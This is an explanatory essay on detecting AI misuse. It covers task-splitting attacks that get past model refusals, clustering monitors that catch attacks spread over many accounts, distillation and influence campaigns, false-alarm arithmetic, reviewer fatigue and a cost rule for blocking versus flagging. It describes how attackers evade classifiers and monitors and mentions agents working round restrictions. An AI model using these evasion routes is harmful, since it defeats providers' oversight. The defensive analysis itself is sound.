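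Testing this requires questions that the weak model gets wrong and the strong one refuses. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing biology and cybersecurity questions to make them more dangerous. They kept a question if several strong, unrestricted models agreed on the answer, Claude refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. This left 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions out of 4,800 candidates. The table gives the share of the biology questions that attackers answered correctly with each model's help.

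| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak tested | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting helped most against GPT-5, which refused almost everything when asked directly. Splitting worked no better than jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused much less. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for some of the correct answers, and newer models have replaced all three. The pattern still makes sense, because strict refusals give an attacker a reason to ask for something that looks harmless.

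### Scoring the user instead of the message

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a monitor could recognise the parts. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety classifier, scored 0.60 on the parts of split questions and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.76 and 0.89. Split questions therefore remained hard to recognise even for a classifier trained on them.

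The researchers next had the monitor assess users. For each user, it keeps a list of the messages that scored highest for harm, up to 30. When a new message arrives, a language model uses the list to assess whether the user is pursuing something harmful. If so, the system denies the user's later requests. Keeping the most recent messages would be simpler, but a busy user's ordinary questions would soon displace the early evidence.

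| Model that judges | AUC, one message at a time | AUC, whole user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters), after training | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model was worse at judging single messages but much better at judging users, probably because finding a connection between messages takes more reasoning than scoring one. The check needs only a short list and one extra call to a model, so a provider could run it before answering, even when the evidence is spread over many messages.

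The researchers assembled each of these artificial users by drawing messages at random from a pool in which the harmless messages were parts of milder biology questions. Even in this setting, false positives rose considerably when harmful messages were only a small share of a user's history. The method also assumes that the provider can trace every message to one person, which fails if that person has forty accounts.

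### Clustering requests as they arrive

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack that spreads a hacking task over separate accounts, described in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. A directing model has the full goal and assigns narrow jobs to stronger helper models, none of which receives the whole task. The test tasks were difficult "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a solver must find text hidden in a practice system. The directing model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of them alone but 37% to 40% with GPT-5.2 helpers.

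A standard monitor scores one conversation at a time. At a modest false positive rate, it caught nearly every attack contained in one conversation, but only 20% of those spread over several.

The researchers' alternative compares each request with earlier ones from all users. It works as follows:

1. A standard monitor gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the request and its context into a list of numbers, *e*, much as Clio does with conversation topics.
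3. The system compares *e* with the centre *c* of each existing cluster. It multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products, written ⟨*e*, *c*⟩. The highest total marks the nearest cluster.
4. If even the highest total is below a set value, the request starts a new cluster with *e* as its centre. Otherwise the request joins the nearest cluster, whose centre the system updates. The system also merges clusters that keep attracting the same activity.
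5. The system stores the request and its score with the cluster and removes duplicates.
6. The request goes on to a second monitor if its own score is high or if its cluster has gathered enough suspicion from other sessions. To measure the cluster's suspicion, the system adds up its *k* highest scores and compares the sum with a threshold. It also requires *k* earlier entries above a minimum score.
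7. The second monitor, a language model, reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier entries and allows or refuses it. Requests that do not reach this step go through.

If the forty accounts each scan one part of a company's network and every request scores 0.4, no request comes near a blocking threshold of 0.9. With *k* set to 5 and a threshold of 1.9 for the sum, the sixth request triggers the second monitor because the scores of the previous five add up to 2.0. The monitor reads those five together and may detect that they all concern the same company. The system has already answered them, but it can refuse the other 35.

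The clusters group similar activity, which need not come from the same attacker. Forty administrators who ask similar questions about their own networks could also end up in one cluster. The second monitor therefore has to distinguish a coordinated attack from a common task. Under its instructions, it should not refuse merely because a prompt mentions vulnerabilities or patching, and it should treat offensive steps that recur across sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within a single session.

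### Recall, false positives and speed

Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among records of programming agents and web chats, with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones. They used GPT-4.1 mini for both the standard monitor and the one with clustering. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. This is probably part of why the standard monitor does better here than the 20% above.

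| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | With clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | With clustering, strict setting | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, strict setting | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clustering, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, looser setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

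The last two rows show the benefit most clearly, since clustering halves the number of harmless conversations interrupted for the same recall. But the number is still large. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor interrupts about 400 conversations in a stream with 27,200 harmless ones.

Clustering also led to earlier detection. The researchers counted the harmful steps an attacker took before the monitor flagged one. At the looser setting, with 100 times as much harmless traffic, their measure for the slowest detections was 25.4 steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor with 68.3% recall. They counted a missed campaign at its full length, so some of this gain comes from missing fewer campaigns rather than catching them sooner. Still, a monitor that intervenes after 25 steps can prevent the rest of the attack.

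For about 99% of requests, the delay stayed close to that of the standard monitor, because the system only had to score the request and find its cluster. The rest also had to wait for the second monitor.

The advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, because the parts of an attack become harder to pick out from unrelated activity. The table's rows use different false positive rates, so they don't show this narrowing directly. A large provider may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so the gain in a real service could be smaller than in these tests. The researchers also treated every hacking puzzle as forbidden, which gave them a clear line between harmful and harmless that a provider doesn't have.

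Six people tried to defeat the monitor for two months, using more than 1,100 user IDs. The monitor became more likely to catch ordinary jailbreaks as related attempts accumulated, which was a better result than expected. People who look for a jailbreak tend to reuse variants of the same prompt, even when they change accounts. Attackers who disguise their work well enough can still complete part of a task unnoticed.

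Detecting split tasks is therefore mostly an engineering problem, except for the first few requests in an attack. But an attacker can also split the work between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious activity is rarely limited to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. No provider then has all the parts, but several could find them by sharing what they know.

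### Mass copying of a model's answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is harmless on a small scale and permitted for many purposes. A company that copies a competitor's model without permission needs a huge number of answers, and a single request gives little sign of the copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a prompt that an ordinary customer might well write, asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

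In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. DeepSeek's share was about 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total, so volume alone would hardly have revealed it. Anthropic cites synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods across the accounts.

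The campaigns continued, and from May to July 2026 operators affiliated with Alibaba collected over 151 million exchanges, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of up to about 860 each. Accounts that busy stand out more, though automated programming tools can also send hundreds of requests a day.

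Anthropic made the accusations in all these cases, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Fortune (2026) reported the February claims as allegations. Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's evidence for naming particular developers, such as technical data that matched the profiles of their staff. But the detection problem is the same whoever was behind the accounts.

Providers can sometimes recognise mass copying of a model before it ends. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning. Google's systems recognised the attack in real time and reduced the risk. Each of those prompts may have contained a recognisable instruction, which would make the campaign easier to spot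 than one built from ordinary questions.

Copying can continue after the provider recognises it. Anthropic says that when it banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. However, copying causes harm gradually, so each day the provider blocks the traffic leaves the copier with fewer answers.

### Influence operations

Recognising a covert influence campaign is harder, because much of the evidence is on other companies' platforms. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company traced to China. One group wrote short comments saying that data centres for AI were raising household electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely believe this, and the operators posted their comments next to links to genuine news stories. The comments were deceptive because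 people in China were posing as Americans, which nobody could tell from a single comment.

Part of the pattern existed only on X. OpenAI connected its second group, which wrote about tariffs and technology, to a wider network on X whose accounts reposted one another's material. Accounts from both quoted the same unrelated post within hours of each other. These accounts were new and had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them without OpenAI's help. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes a different operation, in which six X accounts posted comments from a batch that one ChatGPT account had generated. Inside ChatGPT, the request for those comments might have looked like a marketing employee asking for several drafts.

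A Russian campaign left even less evidence with the provider. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly for posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed group of experts based in Israel. OpenAI's investigators followed the posts to the institute's website, checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. ChatGPT had written none of the articles on the site, so the strongest evidence of deception was on the public web.

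Some individual requests in these campaigns were suspicious even without the wider pattern. The Russian operators told ChatGPT to remove linguistic signs that they were Russian. The Chinese accounts in the data centre campaign asked for help with work reports on building believable accounts that platforms would not detect. Any one of those reports would have been good reason to flag the user at once.

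This limit, too, is largely a matter of engineering. A monitor with web access could have looked up the institute and compared its articles with the originals before ChatGPT wrote another post. Connecting ChatGPT accounts with X accounts requires cooperation between companies, or investigators who search X for text that ChatGPT produced. But no monitor at OpenAI can recognise in advance what a user will do with a comment that anyone might have written.

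### Checks too expensive to run on everything

Some checks could work before the AI replies but take too much computation to run on every request. Clio, for example, groups a whole collection of conversations at once. Brown and colleagues considered repeating such a grouping for each new request and estimated that the work grows with the square of the number of stored conversations. With a million stored conversations, each request would require on the order of a trillion comparisons. Comparing the new request with each stored conversation would take a million comparisons, and if the conversations form 5,000 clusters, comparing it with only the cluster centres would take 5,000.

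The reduction let a provider run the check between a request and its reply, instead of only occasionally. For single exchanges, Anthropic's probe also cut the cost of its classifiers to a small fraction of the previous generation's. Whether a check is too expensive therefore depends on current methods and budgets, so any claim that it is should say when it was made.

The cost of expert investigation has fallen less than that of any other check. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 separate biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Identifying the worrying ones takes someone who understands the biology and knows something about the institutions. A provider can do this for 35 projects but not for every biologist who uses its models. Better automated investigators might eventually make that possible, so this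 too is an engineering limit, though perhaps a long-lasting one.

### Methods nobody has seen before

A classifier learns from examples, so it may miss a method it has no examples of. One developer sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic says most failed, but the developer used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Anthropic could train a classifier on those techniques only after someone had tried them.

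Providers turn past cases into blocking rules. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the findings to extend its probes to further high-risk behaviour. When another attacker behaves the same way, the provider already knows the method.

The first use of an unfamiliar technique may still fail, because a monitor can judge what a request would achieve, however the user words it. Anthropic's summarising monitor flagged attempts to buy components for explosives although nobody had listed that harm, and the clustering monitor caught jailbreaks although it was built to find hacking tasks that users had split up. The series of 12,000 requests was also suspicious as a whole, even if each technique in it was unfamiliar.

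So new kinds of harmful activity are hard to recognise mostly because of engineering limits. Some first uses will always get through because no real monitor has the expert judgment of the imaginary monitor. Better monitors should let fewer through.

### Permission and purpose

A request may not show whether a penetration tester has permission. Google describes how members of APT31, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, told Gemini that they were security researchers trying out a tool. They asked it to analyse the results of attack techniques against specific targets in the United States. A real tester with a signed contract could have sent the same request.

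Suppose that authorised testers and intruders send exactly the same requests. A monitor that reads only the requests must then treat both groups alike:

share of intruders blocked = share of authorised testers blocked

If intruders and honest testers look the same to the monitor, its recall equals its false positive rate. A threshold that stops 80% of the intruders also stops 80% of the honest testers, and a better classifier cannot change this. In practice the groups differ somewhat, and intruders make mistakes. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that failures in the attackers' own security helped it disrupt their campaigns. But a monitor can use only the differences that appear in the data it receives.

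Waiting 30 days doesn't supply the missing fact about the contract either, unless the user mentions it in that time. The provider might never recognise such activity from its own records, even afterwards, so it depends on someone else, such as a network owner who complains. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists partners and public sources, as well as the company's own detection tools, as starting points for investigations.

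In two cases, individual exchanges did not reveal the harmful purpose. Google found malware, which it calls HONESTCUE, that sends Gemini a fixed request for program code and uses the result to download and run more malware. The request isn't malicious by itself, and Google learned its purpose by examining samples of the malware. Anthropic found a Chinese company that had built more than 20 dating apps, in which over 4,700 AI characters talked to at least 25,000 people during two weeks in April 2026. The company advertised the service as fully human. Its instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play service, and according to Anthropic, no single exchange showed the deception or how the apps made money.

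Biology may be the most serious example. In one case, Anthropic's classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that would alter a virus to spread more easily and evade immunity. The research could support vaccine development or make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated further partly because of a fact about the applicant rather than the biology: the work was to take place at a military research institute. In two cases about toxins, the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had intended this because the same compounds could become medicines. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

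Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in such technical areas, and that only programmes for trusted users can safely offer the most advanced biological help. The argument is sound when legitimate and malicious users make identical requests. The conclusion also suits a company that sells verified access, but the argument does not depend on that.

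Verification works because it supplies the missing fact before the request is made. A provider that knows an account belongs to a security company does not have to guess this from the wording. An organisation that can check its own testers' targets against its contracts may never have to wait until afterwards to tell whether a test was authorised.

The provider can reduce the problem but not remove it. Even when it knows who someone is, it may not know whether a particular client agreed to a particular test, and people also cheat the verification. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited its arrangements for education, security research and start-ups, and it has since tightened the checks there. In one of the biology cases, an account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so verifying the account holder would have revealed little about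 the scientist who wrote the request.

### Facts that do not exist yet

Permission can exist without the provider seeing it, but whether a violent fantasy will become a plan may still be undecided. A user who writes a story about killing a colleague may have no intention of doing it and may not know what they will want in a month, so even a monitor that could read their mind today couldn't tell whether they will later plan to do it.

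A hidden intention, by contrast, can in principle be recognised at the time. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that one group of hackers used Gemini to search for email addresses and login details, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all those accounts. The hackers presumably already intended to do this when they made the searches. With better information about who they were, Google could have recognised the searches as preparation for phishing.

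When a user has not yet decided to cause harm, a monitor can only estimate the risk that they will. Suppose one in 1,000 people who write such stories later makes a plan, and nothing in the stories distinguishes this person. Flagging all 1,000 would catch this person along with 999 who never make a plan. A perfect monitor would correctly assign each of them a risk of 0.1%, but it would not have recognised a plan, because nobody had made one yet.

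Waiting helps here, unlike with permission, because new facts can appear in the conversation. If the user stops writing about an invented colleague and starts asking when a real one leaves work, the risk changes. A monitor that has kept the earlier messages can detect the change, perhaps in time for the provider to act.

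## False alarms, missed cases and the choice between blocking and flagging

When harmful use is rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor's false positive rate is very low. In an invented example, a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations |
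|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Monitor raises an alarm | 90 | About 10,000 |
| Monitor stays silent | 10 | About 9,989,900 |

Only 90 of about 10,090 alarms are right, which is less than 1%. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, one day's alarms take about 840 hours, or a full working day for about 105 people. The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, is:

share of alarms that are right = (b × recall) / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false positive rate)

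A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% can still raise mostly false alarms if the events it looks for are rare. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes a hypothetical small office network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. Even a system that detected every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that rate, 58% of alarms would still be real if the system detected only 70% of intrusions, so the share of real alarms depends much more on the false positive rate than on recall.

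The same is true of the AI provider. Raising its monitor's recall from 90% to 100% would increase the share of correct alarms only from 0.9% to 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current level would increase that share to about 8%.

Axelsson also worried about how people would respond to false alarms. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. He expected security staff to learn to ignore such alarms even if they had time to investigate them all. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, reports that the problem persists and cites one large operations centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

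### How accurate misuse detectors are

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared detectors from different suppliers on a benchmark called BELLS. They collected 990 harmless, borderline and harmful prompts across 11 categories of harm, then made more than 5,000 disguised versions, for example by encoding the text, wrapping it in a story, or having another model reword it until it worked. They tested five specialised safety products and several general language models, which they simply asked to classify each prompt as harmful or not.

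The general models mostly did better than the specialised products. GPT-4 detected about 87% of harmful prompts, both direct and disguised, with a false positive rate of 1.5%. NeMo, the best of the specialised products, had a false positive rate of 18.9%. LLM Guard, another specialised product, detected no more than about 3% of the direct harmful prompts in any category. The researchers concluded that some products detect the surface features of familiar jailbreaks but not the meaning of the request.

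GPT-4's recall is close to the 90% in the example, but its false positive rate is 15 times as high. On 10 million conversations a day, it would raise about 150,000 false alarms and require over 1,500 reviewers.

BELLS used models that are now old. It tested only single prompts and could not include the classifiers that large providers run internally, such as Anthropic's weapons classifiers, which flagged only 0.05% of live traffic. The benchmark is better evidence about products a business might buy than about what the largest providers can achieve.

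Mariaccia and colleagues also found that models often answer prompts that they classify as harmful. Mistral Large answered more than half of such prompts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30%. A provider can therefore benefit from running a second copy of the same model as a monitor, because a model that fails to refuse a request may still classify it as harmful when asked.

### What a second stage changes

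Suppose the provider adds a slower classifier that examines only the first monitor's alarms. It has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. It passes on 81 of the 90 harmful conversations and 100 of the 10,000 harmless ones. Now 45% of alarms are correct, and two people can review them all, but the number of missed cases rises by nine a day to 19.

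That result depends heavily on the two classifiers making different mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for penetration testing, explains that the error rates of two stages multiply only if the stages err independently, and warns that two prompts to the same model are just "one detector with extra latency". If the second classifier repeats the first one's mistake on half of the harmless conversations, about 5,050 false alarms remain. Fewer than 2% of alarms are then right, and the provider needs more than 50 reviewers instead of two.

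Results from Claude Code suggest that this warning is too strong. By default, the tool used to ask its user for permission before many actions. In "auto mode", a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages, which use the same model and input but different final instructions. The first stage gives an immediate yes or no and has instructions to err towards blocking. If it would block the action, the second stage reasons step by step before deciding.

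| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data thefts missed (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, so asking the same model again can help if it has more room to reason. But the figures don't show how the second stage would perform on its own, and the first stage may mainly save computing by handling the easy cases. The miss rates are also rough because they are based on only 52 real dangerous actions.

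In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. More reasoning by the classifier did not settle what the user had permitted.

A second stage can also reduce reviewers' work by blocking more cases automatically. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested this on 5,000 records of input to AI tools. A language model examined 1,628 of the records waiting for human review and moved 1,492 to automatic denial, of which 1,443 were malicious. This reduced the share of records waiting for a person from 68.5% to 38.6%. The model was less reliable at clearing records, as 33 of the 90 it judged harmless were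 attacks. The system kept all 90 in the queue for human review.

At least 29% of the records in that test were malicious. In live traffic, where attacks are much rarer, the same model would block far more harmless inputs for each attack it stopped.

### Reviewers make mistakes and get tired

Five minutes per alarm may be optimistic. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that manually checking a software bug warning takes about 20 minutes. At that speed, the provider in the example would need 420 reviewers instead of 105. The best automated filters in that study removed 94% to 98% of false warnings, though a bug is easier to verify than a user's intentions. In *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026), an AI agent averaged 175 seconds to investigate whether someone had taken over a business account. It spent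 most of that time waiting for other tools, so a provider could run many investigations at once.

Reviewers who have more time can still make the wrong decision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked on programming tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

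The study supports a product that Anthropic sells, and the testers had less to lose than they would on their own projects. They were also trying to finish another task, while a safety reviewer's whole job is to examine suspicious records. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the share of harmful conversations that trained reviewers would miss. The decline over a session is more relevant, since reviewers also see one harmless case after another.

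Other evidence suggests that people pay more attention when a decision seems to matter. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of Claude's plans. Many of those rejections probably reflect dislike of a plan rather than safety concerns, but they show that users don't approve everything automatically. The classifier isn't reliable everywhere either. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of risky actions in a test on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

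In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated how many cases a system should send to a reviewer who gets tired. Turan assumed that the reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of cases. After that, each case reduces the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With that number set at 25, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through.

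These percentages are high because Turan chose 125 difficult actions and used a weak automated guard. He also assumed reviewer fatigue instead of measuring it, so harm from too much review was to be expected. Anthropic's testers got worse with repetition, but they missed most dangerous commands even at the start. The simulation is therefore useful mainly for showing how a flag can do damage. Each harmless case sent to a reviewer uses attention that the reviewer may need later for a harmful one.

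Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as harmful. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious one rated 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one 87. Real reviewers may differ less, especially if they have a detailed policy, but some apparent mistakes will always be disagreements about what the policy prohibits.

### A rule for choosing

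A provider can compare blocking and flagging by estimating what each would cost. The rule below applies a general principle that Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out for classifiers, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. It uses five quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the request is harmful.
- *H* is the size of the harm if nobody prevents any of it.
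- *r* is the share of the harm that a response after the flag can still avert.
- *B* is the cost of blocking a harmless request.
- *R* is the cost of a review.

Assume for now that a block prevents all the harm. Blocking then has a cost only if the request is harmless:

expected cost of blocking = (1 − p)B

Flagging always costs a review. If the request is harmful, the provider also has to count the harm that comes too soon for anyone to prevent:

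expected cost of flagging = R + p(1 − r)H

Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p)B is less than R + p(1 − r)H. Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives B − R < p(B + (1 − r)H), so the provider should block when:

p > (B − R) / (B + (1 − r)H)

This example assumes that a wrongful block costs $10, a review $1 and the harm $1,000. Only the ratios between these amounts matter.

| Share a later response can avert (r) | Possible example | Block when p exceeds |
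|---|---|---|
| 0 | Medical records that an agent is about to publish | About 0.9% |
| 0.9 | A fraudulent payment that a bank can probably stop | About 8% |
| 0.99 | Deleted files with a reliable backup | 45% |

The harm is the same size in each row, but the threshold rises fiftyfold as the harm becomes easier to prevent afterwards. Severity alone therefore can't determine whether to block.

The provider can also let a request through without review, with an expected loss of *pH*. Flagging has a lower expected loss than this when *p* exceeds R / (rH). For the payment, the provider should therefore let requests through when *p* is below about 0.11%, flag them between there and 8%, and block the rest. For the medical records, a review would come too late to help, so the provider should block the request if *p* exceeds B / (B + H), or about 1%, and otherwise let it through. With these values,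 flagging is worthwhile only if a later response can avert at least about a tenth of the harm.

The probability *p* is the chance that an alarm is right, which is different from the classifier's score. In the example with 10 million conversations, only 0.9% of the first monitor's alarms are right, however high the scores are. If these alarms concern payments like the one in the table, the provider should flag the payments rather than block them. An alarm that also passes the independent second stage has a 45% chance of being right, which is high enough to justify blocking the payment request.

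### How the costs change the answer

The harm done by a wrongful block varies greatly. When auto mode blocks a harmless action, Anthropic says, Claude usually just tries another way, so the mistake only causes a retry. Shutting a company out of its own account does much more harm. This helps explain why the system in *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* acts automatically on most accounts but keeps human reviewers for some managed business accounts, where a false positive would do the most damage. In the payment example, raising *B* from 10 to 200 raises the blocking threshold from 8% to 66%.

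If a wrongful block costs less than a review, blocking is always cheaper than flagging under the rule. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* proposes a version of this. A provider might be able to afford human review of only the most suspicious 0.2% of biology requests, but it could refuse the most suspicious 2% or send them to a weaker model. It would then block some requests that are not suspicious enough to justify a review.

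The cost of review also varies, rising when the queue is long because each new case delays the others and tires the reviewers. If *R* rises from 1 to 5 in the payment example, the range for flagging shrinks from 0.11%–8% to about 0.56%–4.5%. An overloaded provider should therefore let more low-risk requests through without review and block more high-risk ones.

Reviewers' mistakes reduce *r*. Suppose a prompt response could avert 90% of the harm, but reviewers recognise only 60% of the harmful cases that reach them. Flagging then averts 54% of the harm on average, and the threshold for blocking falls from 8% to about 2%. A provider that assumes its reviewers are always right will flag some requests that it should have blocked.

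The rule leaves out the effect on an innocent person whose conversation a stranger reads, and the effect of a mistaken ban, which depends partly on whether the user can appeal. Both make flagging less attractive. Nobody can measure these effects precisely, and *H* is especially uncertain for harms that have never happened. The rule is still useful because a provider that applies it has to explain its choice. For instance, a provider that blocks at a probability of 1% must think that the harm is very large, that a late response would achieve little, or that a wrongful block hardly matters.

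### When a blocked user tries again

We have assumed so far that a block prevents all the harm, but a blocked user can reword the request, open another account or switch to another model. If a classifier has a 90% chance of blocking each attempt and the attempts are independent, a user who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one through.

Let *s* be the share of the harm that a block really averts, once these further attempts are taken into account. The rule becomes:

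p > (B − R) / (B + (s − r)H)

In the payment example, *r* is 0.9. The threshold is 8%, as before, if blocks avert all the harm, 15% if they avert 95% of it, and 90% if they avert 90%. If they avert only 80%, the denominator is negative and flagging is cheaper however likely the harm is. A provider that never follows up its blocks may therefore do worse than one that lets the request through and has a reviewer call the bank.

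The provider can both block the request and send it to a reviewer, who can stop the user from trying again. Suppose this prevents 95% of the harm, compared with 80% for a block alone and 90% for a flag alone. Blocking with review is then the best option when *p* exceeds about 17%. Below that, the risk of interrupting an honest user outweighs the extra protection.

Limiting attempts can also make blocks more effective. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode stops and asks the user to decide. This works against an agent that keeps looking for a way round a restriction, but less well against a malicious user, who can start a new session.

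### Must a provider block the most severe harms?

Many people think that a provider must block requests that could lead to a catastrophe, because a flag would come too late. The argument has three premises:

1. A single success would cause unacceptable harm.
2. The harm would happen before anyone could respond to a flag.
3. Blocking would reliably prevent it.

The first premise is plausible for some harms. Clifford gives the example of a user who builds a biological weapon with a future model's help. A provider can't treat such an event as just another error to fix by improving its classifier afterwards.

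However, a harm can be severe without being fast. Building a biological weapon may take weeks, while an agent could shut down a power station in a few seconds, before anyone could respond. The case for blocking is therefore much stronger for the power station, even if the weapon could kill more people. Defenders of blocking can reply that nobody knows how many answers a weapon builder needs, and that the most useful answer might come first. If so, the provider should assume a low *r* until it has better evidence.

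The third premise is the weakest, because people keep finding jailbreaks. A provider therefore also needs to search its records for requests that got past the block, especially when the harm would take weeks to happen and finding the request might still prevent it.

Blocking also has a limit when the possible harm is very large. Suppose that the harm is 100 million on the scale where a wrongful block counts as 10, and that a later response can't avert any of it. The provider should then block whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1 in 10 million. But in the example with 10 million conversations, about 1 in a million of those that the monitor passes is still harmful. That is above the threshold, so the provider would have to block every conversation, which amounts to not offering the model at all. Clifford similarly suggests that developers may have to hold back sufficiently dangerous models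 until they have better ways to prevent misuse. They could also limit the dangerous abilities to users they have verified, which lowers *p* before anyone makes a request.

So the argument justifies blocking when a harm is severe and happens too fast for anyone to respond. For severe harms that develop slowly, it justifies blocking as one layer of protection, but it doesn't show that flagging is useless.

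### Can flagging with identity checks and bans be enough?

Redwood Research argued the opposite when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were the leading models. It proposed removing dangerous biology from the main model's training data and offering a separate biology model to users who had proved their identity, for instance with a passport. Several automated monitors would look for suspicious requests, and experts would read those that seemed most suspicious. Users caught seeking help with bioterrorism would face a permanent ban and possible prosecution.

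This argument has four premises:

1. An attacker needs many answers to cause a catastrophe.
2. Each request gives the provider another chance to catch the attacker.
3. Catching one request is enough to stop the attacker in time.
4. Identity checks prevent the attacker from coming back under another name.

A monitor that catches too few requests to be much use for blocking can still be very effective for flagging attackers after the fact. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and the monitors have only a 5% chance of catching each request. The chance of missing all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the provider has a 99.4% chance of catching the attacker. Redwood Research assumes a false positive rate of 0.1% for these monitors.

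The chance of catching the attacker falls quickly if the attacker needs fewer answers, to 79% with 30 requests and 23% with five. Redwood Research thought that an attacker would likely need hundreds of requests, but acknowledged that between one and 30 might be enough if some answers were exceptionally good. Models in 2026 can do much more with a single request, so the assumption that an attacker needs hundreds is weaker now than when Redwood Research made it.

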